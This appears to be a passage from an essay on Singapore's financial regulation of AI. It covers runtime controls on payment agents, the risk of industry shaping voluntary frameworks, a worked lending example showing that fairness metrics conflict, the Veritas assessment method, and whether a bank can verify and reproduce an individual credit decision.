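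1. checks the agent's identity and the authority it has been given;
2. compares the payment with the institution's stored controls and risk limits;
3. approves the payment, rejects it, sends it to a person for review, or lets it through with a flag for monitoring;
4. records the proposed payment, the rules applied and the outcome in a log designed to reveal tampering.

A firm can build these checks into the agent, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems.

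Runtime control fills a gap because tests before launch cannot cover everything an agent might later try to do, and an agent may act too fast for a person to step in. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes the added question as whether a system should be allowed to take a particular action in a particular context.

The checkpoint's value depends on the rules it applies, though, and each institution sets its own. If a bank's rules allowed a credit agent to turn down reliable self-employed applicants, the software could approve and accurately record every refusal. SAFR can stop an agent from exceeding its mandate, but someone else has to judge whether the mandate treats customers fairly.

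The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Several of these companies earn money from payments, so they would gain if agents made more of them. They also know a lot about how payments go wrong, which is a good reason to involve them. A consumer body could have asked different questions, such as how a customer would cancel an agent's authority or dispute a payment the agent had made.

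Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether SAFR points to future supervisory expectations. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate either. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary aimed at firms, argues from MAS's record that its AI frameworks begin as voluntary documents developed with industry and later become supervisory expectations. It therefore advises firms to assume that inspectors will one day ask about SAFR, and to join the working group now because those "in the room" shape the next version.

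Charltons Quantum meant this as business advice, but it describes what worries critics of soft regulation. A voluntary paper attracts less scrutiny than a proposed rule. If MAS later bases its expectations on the paper, the firms that wrote it will already have settled the vocabulary and standard practices, and a consumer group responding to the consultation will have to argue against a system that banks have paid to install. The prediction is plausible, though MAS took eight years to move from the FEAT principles to the Guidelines and held a public consultation in which it turned down some of industry's main requests.

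MAS is giving industry a continuing role. In March 2026 it announced a working group of MindForge members and other practitioners to develop safeguards for newer technologies such as agents. The Future of Finance Institute will also produce an updated risk toolkit for agents. The institute's board will have representatives from MAS, major financial institutions, technology firms and academia, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026). Academics may bring some independence, but the plan reserves no place for customers, and the institute will be advising on when to limit adoption even though it was set up to promote it.

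On 17 November 2026, Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS who now chairs the Global Finance & Technology Network, said banks and wealth managers must strictly limit AI agents' autonomy over clients' money. He warned that existing safeguards might not contain the new risks. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, quotes him as asking why an agent should have "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager".

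The next day, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, made safe transactions by AI agents one of three national AI missions for finance, alongside preventing financial crime and financing small businesses (Gan, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026). On 19 November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, told consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts, because the safeguards were insufficient (AsiaOne, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, 2026).

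Chia's warning is some evidence against capture, since he was discouraging customers from using a technology that MAS and many firms want to promote. He also announced that MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol, so that a bank can tell whom an agent represents and what it may do, and a sandbox, or controlled trial, for agents that make payments or manage a company's cash. MAS argues that it will learn about both benefits and safeguards from such trials. That is a sensible reason to work with banks, because MAS can't learn how agents behave in a payment system from a consultation paper.

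Some questions about agents are not technical, however. Chia asked who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions. If an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, a log can show what happened, but not whether the customer, the bank or the agent's developer should bear the loss. Banks and developers have a financial stake in the answer, and they are already in the working groups.

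MAS could open its planned 2027 consultation on agents to the public, as it did with the Guidelines, and invite a body such as the Consumers Association of Singapore to help draft the questions.

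## What fairness metrics can and cannot show

A fairness metric measures how a system's decisions or errors differ between groups, for example by comparing the shares of men and women whose loan applications a bank approves. A consumer group helping to write MAS's guidance would probably ask for such metrics because they can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could spot. But the metrics can't determine whether the pattern is acceptable, and MAS's fairness principles depend on that judgement.

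The first two of the four FEAT fairness principles allow a firm to systematically disadvantage individuals or groups, or use personal attributes as inputs, only if it can justify doing so. Under the other two, the firm should regularly review its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias, and its decisions to check that the models behave as intended.

FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on financial inclusion, reprints the first two principles under the heading "Justifiability". Whether a bank meets either one depends largely on what counts as "justified". Suppose a bank's model refuses more applicants in their twenties because they have short credit histories. The bank might argue that short histories predict default, and a critic might reply that it could have looked at rent payments instead.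 A fairness metric can measure the gap between age groups, but it can't show whether the gap is justified.

Staff at the ACPR, France's supervisor of banks and insurers, make a similar distinction in a discussion paper that is not the authority's official position. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026) separates a disparity, which is a difference between groups, from discrimination, which involves a judgement about what is right in the context. Courts sometimes make that judgement. In its 2011 Test-Achats ruling, the EU's Court of Justice barred insurers from pricing by sex, even where statistics supported a difference, such as women's lower rate of car accidents. Under the FEAT principles, the firm is the first to decide whether accurate prediction is a good enough reason to treat groups differently.

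### Three measures of the same lender

A hypothetical lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 800 would repay a loan, and in group B, 500 would. The lender's model approves 80% of the applicants in each group who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Repayers approved | 640 | 400 |
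| Defaulters approved | 40 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 68% | 50% |
| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 94% | 80% |

There are at least three ways to judge this lender:

- **Approval-rate parity** means that the lender approves the same share of each group. It fails, by 18 percentage points.
- **Equal true and false positive rates** mean that it approves the same share of repayers in each group, and the same share of defaulters. It passes exactly, at 80% and 20%.
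- **Equal repayment rates among approved applicants** mean that an approval is equally reliable in each group. It fails, by 14 points.

Chhun and colleagues call the three families of metrics independence, separation and sufficiency. Their definition of sufficiency is slightly broader than the one used here, since it also covers how reliable a refusal is.

The two failures suggest opposite biases. Group B's lower approval rate suggests that the lender treats it worse than group A, but its approved members default more than three times as often as group A's, which suggests that the lender is more lenient with group B. A person who would repay has the same 80% chance of a loan in either group.

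A little algebra shows why the lender can't simply fix this. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

- approval rate = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *p*
- repayers per defaulter among approved applicants = (*t* ÷ *f*) × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the approval rates must differ too, unless *t* equals *f*, in which case the model is no better than a lottery. By the second formula, the ratio of repayers to defaulters among approved applicants is the group's starting ratio multiplied by *t* ÷ *f*, which is 4 here. Group A goes from 4:1 to 16:1, a 94% repayment rate, and group B goes from 1:1 to 4:1, an 80% rate. The two repayment rates can match only if the groups started with the same ratio or the model never approves a defaulter.

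If the lender equalised approval rates by raising group B's to 68%, it would have to approve 680 people in a group where only 500 would repay, so at least 180 defaulters would get loans, up from 100. If it lowered group A's rate to 50% instead, it would turn away at least 300 people who would have repaid. It could equalise repayment rates at 94% by approving 320 repayers and 20 defaulters in group B, but it would then refuse 36% of that group's repayers, compared with 20% of group A's.

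A better model would reduce these drawbacks but not remove the conflict. Even a perfect model, which approved every repayer and no defaulter, would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B. When risk differs between groups, a lender cannot in general satisfy all of these metrics at once, an impossibility result that Chhun and colleagues report from the research literature.

Passing or failing one of the metrics does not establish whether a bank has treated people fairly. That judgement depends largely on why repayment rates differ between groups. Chhun and colleagues point out that unequal access to education, work and credit can give groups different risk profiles, which a model then learns as if they were neutral facts. Someone who gives that history great weight will tend to favour equal approval rates, but a critic could reply that a loan the borrower can't repay does not make up for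 earlier disadvantage.

### How the Veritas method works

When fairness measures conflict, a bank needs some way to choose between them. According to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness*, MAS started the work by asking, if society demands that a bank's AI is fair, "what is the bank to actually do?" Veritas answered in January 2021 with a method for assessing AI systems against the four fairness principles, which Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body, helped to write.

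The fullest short account of it comes from one of the people who designed it. As McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, describes the method, a bank would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Set the effort by the risk.** A system that affects many people, makes serious decisions or acts with little supervision gets a full assessment. A small research model might get none.
2. **List the harms and benefits.** The system's owners, meaning the people responsible for designing, building and running it, work out whom it affects and how.
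3. **State a fairness objective.** From that list, the owners derive one or more measures and commit themselves to what they think fair results would look like, preferably while they are still designing the system.
4. **Answer 18 questions.** The owners give evidence that the system meets the objective they stated.
5. **Hand the answers to an independent assessor,** who judges how well the system aligns with the principles.

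According to Li (2021), Veritas aims to provide a "standardized and modular" method. Its designers standardized the questions but deliberately did not standardize the measure of fairness.

Starting from harms can lead a bank to measures that aren't in textbooks. In one case study of an invented system for marketing personal loans, the team assumed that if marketing persuades someone to take a loan they wouldn't otherwise have taken, the system is partly responsible for what follows. The team therefore measured how much higher the default rate was among customers the system had prompted than among those who came to the bank unprompted, both overall and for groups at particular risk. Comparing how many men and women received the advertisement would have missed this harm, because bad loans can be spread evenly between the two groups.

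### Should the owner choose the measure?

The method's main principle is that a system's owner should decide what fairness means for that system. McCalman argues that people disagree about fairness for good reasons. An employer might use gender quotas to offset past discrimination, or hide applicants' gender. Both approaches have serious defenders, and they lead to different hires. Choosing a fairness metric is also an ethical choice, so a single metric for all of finance would impose one ethical view on systems as different as a loan model and a fraud detector. McCalman added that in early 2021 no jurisdiction had specified which measures to use in which circumstances, so the choice fell to owners by default.

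The method also has the practical advantage of separating the question of what would be fair from the question of whether the system does what its owner promised. An expert can answer the second question from the evidence. McCalman suggests that customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public could then challenge the bank's answer to the first, if the bank shared the relevant parts of its assessment with them.

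The objection is that the firm sets its own test. The hypothetical lender above could calculate all three metrics, find that its error rates match, and then declare equal error rates to be its objective. Its report would truthfully show perfect equality on that measure without mentioning the 18-point gap in approvals. Asking owners to commit to an objective at the design stage makes this harder, but many banks already had models in use when the method appeared, and their owners can see the results before choosing an objective. The independent assessor also provides some protection, but an assessor who mainly checks evidence against the owner's objective may not question the objective itself.

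McCalman's argument shows that one metric won't suit every use of AI, but it's less convincing as a reason for every bank to choose its own metric for the same use. Two banks that offer personal loans to the same public can do much the same harm to the people they wrongly refuse, and it is hard to see why one should count wrongful refusals while the other counts approvals. MAS could let banks choose their objective but expect every consumer lender to report all three metrics and explain its choice. Banks would not have to equalise any of the metrics, but they could no longer report only their best number.

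Chhun and colleagues also conclude that the choice of metric can't be fully standardised. But they want firms to make the trade-offs explicit and document them, and they treat the choice as a matter for the whole institution, not just its modelling team. At workshops in 2025, volunteer banks and insurers told the researchers that they expected supervisors to clarify how to apply the existing rules on fairness, which suggests that at least some firms want a little less discretion than the Veritas method gives them.

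### What the numbers leave out

The worked example assumes that the lender knows whether the people it refused would have repaid, which no lender does. A real bank can count its approvals and, after a few years, the repayments among the people it approved. To calculate a true positive rate, it also has to estimate how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, perhaps from their records with other lenders. If the bank is too pessimistic about one group, the model will appear to have refused fewer reliable people in that group than it did.

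A bank also needs to know who belongs to which group. It might not record its customers' ethnicity or religion, and EU data protection law restricts processing such data. Chhun and colleagues consider the long-standard practice of leaving an attribute out of the model to avoid discrimination largely obsolete, because AI models can reconstruct the attribute from proxies such as postcode, type of job contract or banking history. A bank that removes ethnicity from both its model and its records may therefore still disadvantage an ethnic group, and it will no longer have the data to detect this. The second FEAT principle concerns attributes as inputs to decisions, so it need not stop a bank from holding them separately for testing. Firms still need to know which attributes to test, which is presumably one reason ASIFMA asked MAS for clearer guidance on protected attributes.

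Fairness metrics are imprecise for small groups, even when the data exist. If a bank approved 50 people from a group and 40 repaid, the repayment rate is 80%, but with so few people the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths. Chhun and colleagues recommend confidence intervals, which show this uncertainty. The problem gets worse for combinations such as older women of one nationality, because these groups are smaller still. A bank may nevertheless need to examine them, since a disadvantage they face may not show up in the separate figures for age, sex and nationality.

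Most standard metrics also treat every error as equally harmful. McCalman gives the example of a cancelled credit card, which is a nuisance to a wealthy customer and a disaster for someone short of money, so two groups with the same number of wrongful cancellations could suffer very different amounts of harm. Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. A wrongful refusal may leave a family without a home, while a wrongful approval may leave it with debts it can't pay. European consumer credit rules mostly guard against unaffordable loans, as Chhun and colleagues note, whereas the AI Act puts more emphasis on wrongful exclusion. McCalman calls trading off such harms and benefits an unsolved problem, and the method gives owners guidance but no formula.

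These measures do not suit generative AI well either. A chatbot that explains loan products may not approve or refuse anyone, so it would have no approval rate to compare, but it could still give one group worse advice. Chhun and colleagues say that methods for testing such systems exist, but that banks cannot directly use those designed for predictive models.

### One refused applicant

A good fairness result for a group does little to explain to an individual why the bank turned her down. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) argues that a bank can pass a fairness audit and still be unable to show why it made a particular decision. The paper defines this "Verifiability Gap" as the difference between the evidence needed to check a decision and the evidence the bank has kept.

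In one of Han's experiments, on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the new model's explanation would not account for it. The group figures might barely change after such an update, since a few people cross the threshold in each direction.

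Han's remark about fairness audits is an argument that was not tested on audits, but the logic is sound. An average over 1,000 people does not show why the bank refused one of them. How often this matters depends on the system. A bank that runs its own conventional credit model can archive each version with the applicant's data. This is much harder with an AI agent built on another company's model, because the supplier may change things the bank can't see. Han also found that fixing the model's version number did not preserve everything needed to rerun a decision.

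Han also found that a system could give perfectly repeatable answers on real credit applications after losing the ability to tell one case from another, so reproducing a decision is not enough by itself. Some fairness metrics have the same weakness. A model that refused everybody would have identical approval and error rates for every group, so a bank has to read its fairness results alongside a measure of whether the model works.

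### Private results and the 2026 Guidelines

If owners choose their own fairness measures, outsiders need to see the choice to challenge it, and so far they have seen little. According to Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance*, the designers applied the method to live systems at two large banks. But the team used synthetic and open data for its case studies because a full assessment would reveal a system's objectives, its performance and the profiles of its customers. Banks on the team assessed similar systems internally to keep the examples realistic. The case studies show the public how to carry out an assessment, but not how fairly any bank in Singapore treats its applicants.

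McCalman hoped in 2021 that firms would start publishing some or all of their assessments. No financial institution appears to have published a full assessment of a model it uses on customers. Confidentiality justifies withholding customer records and model details, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the fairness objective, the reasons for choosing it and a few totals for large groups.

On 30 June 2022, MAS published a review of how certain financial institutions were putting the fairness principles into practice. According to DataGuidance, the review covered their policies and governance, and how effectively they applied these to AI in use. IAPP's *Singapore financial regulator reviews AI fairness principles* adds that MAS made recommendations and described the sector's work on AI as "ongoing". The review is evidence that MAS followed up on the principles after publishing them. Such a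 review does not replace firms' own results, because a customer needs to know about the model her own bank uses.

The 2026 Guidelines bring fairness into MAS's regular supervision without specifying which measure to use. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, the November 2025 draft would require a firm to define "fair" outcomes for its use of AI and put controls in place to achieve them. This resembles the Veritas idea that an owner should state an objective. MAS's four key expectations for the final text, as reported by Xinhua, do not mention fairness separately.

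Once the life cycle controls are due in October 2028, an inspector could ask how a bank defines fairness and fault it for having no definition. It would be harder to fault a bank for choosing a definition that makes its model look fair, unless the inspector also asked when the bank chose it and how the model scored on the measures the bank left out.
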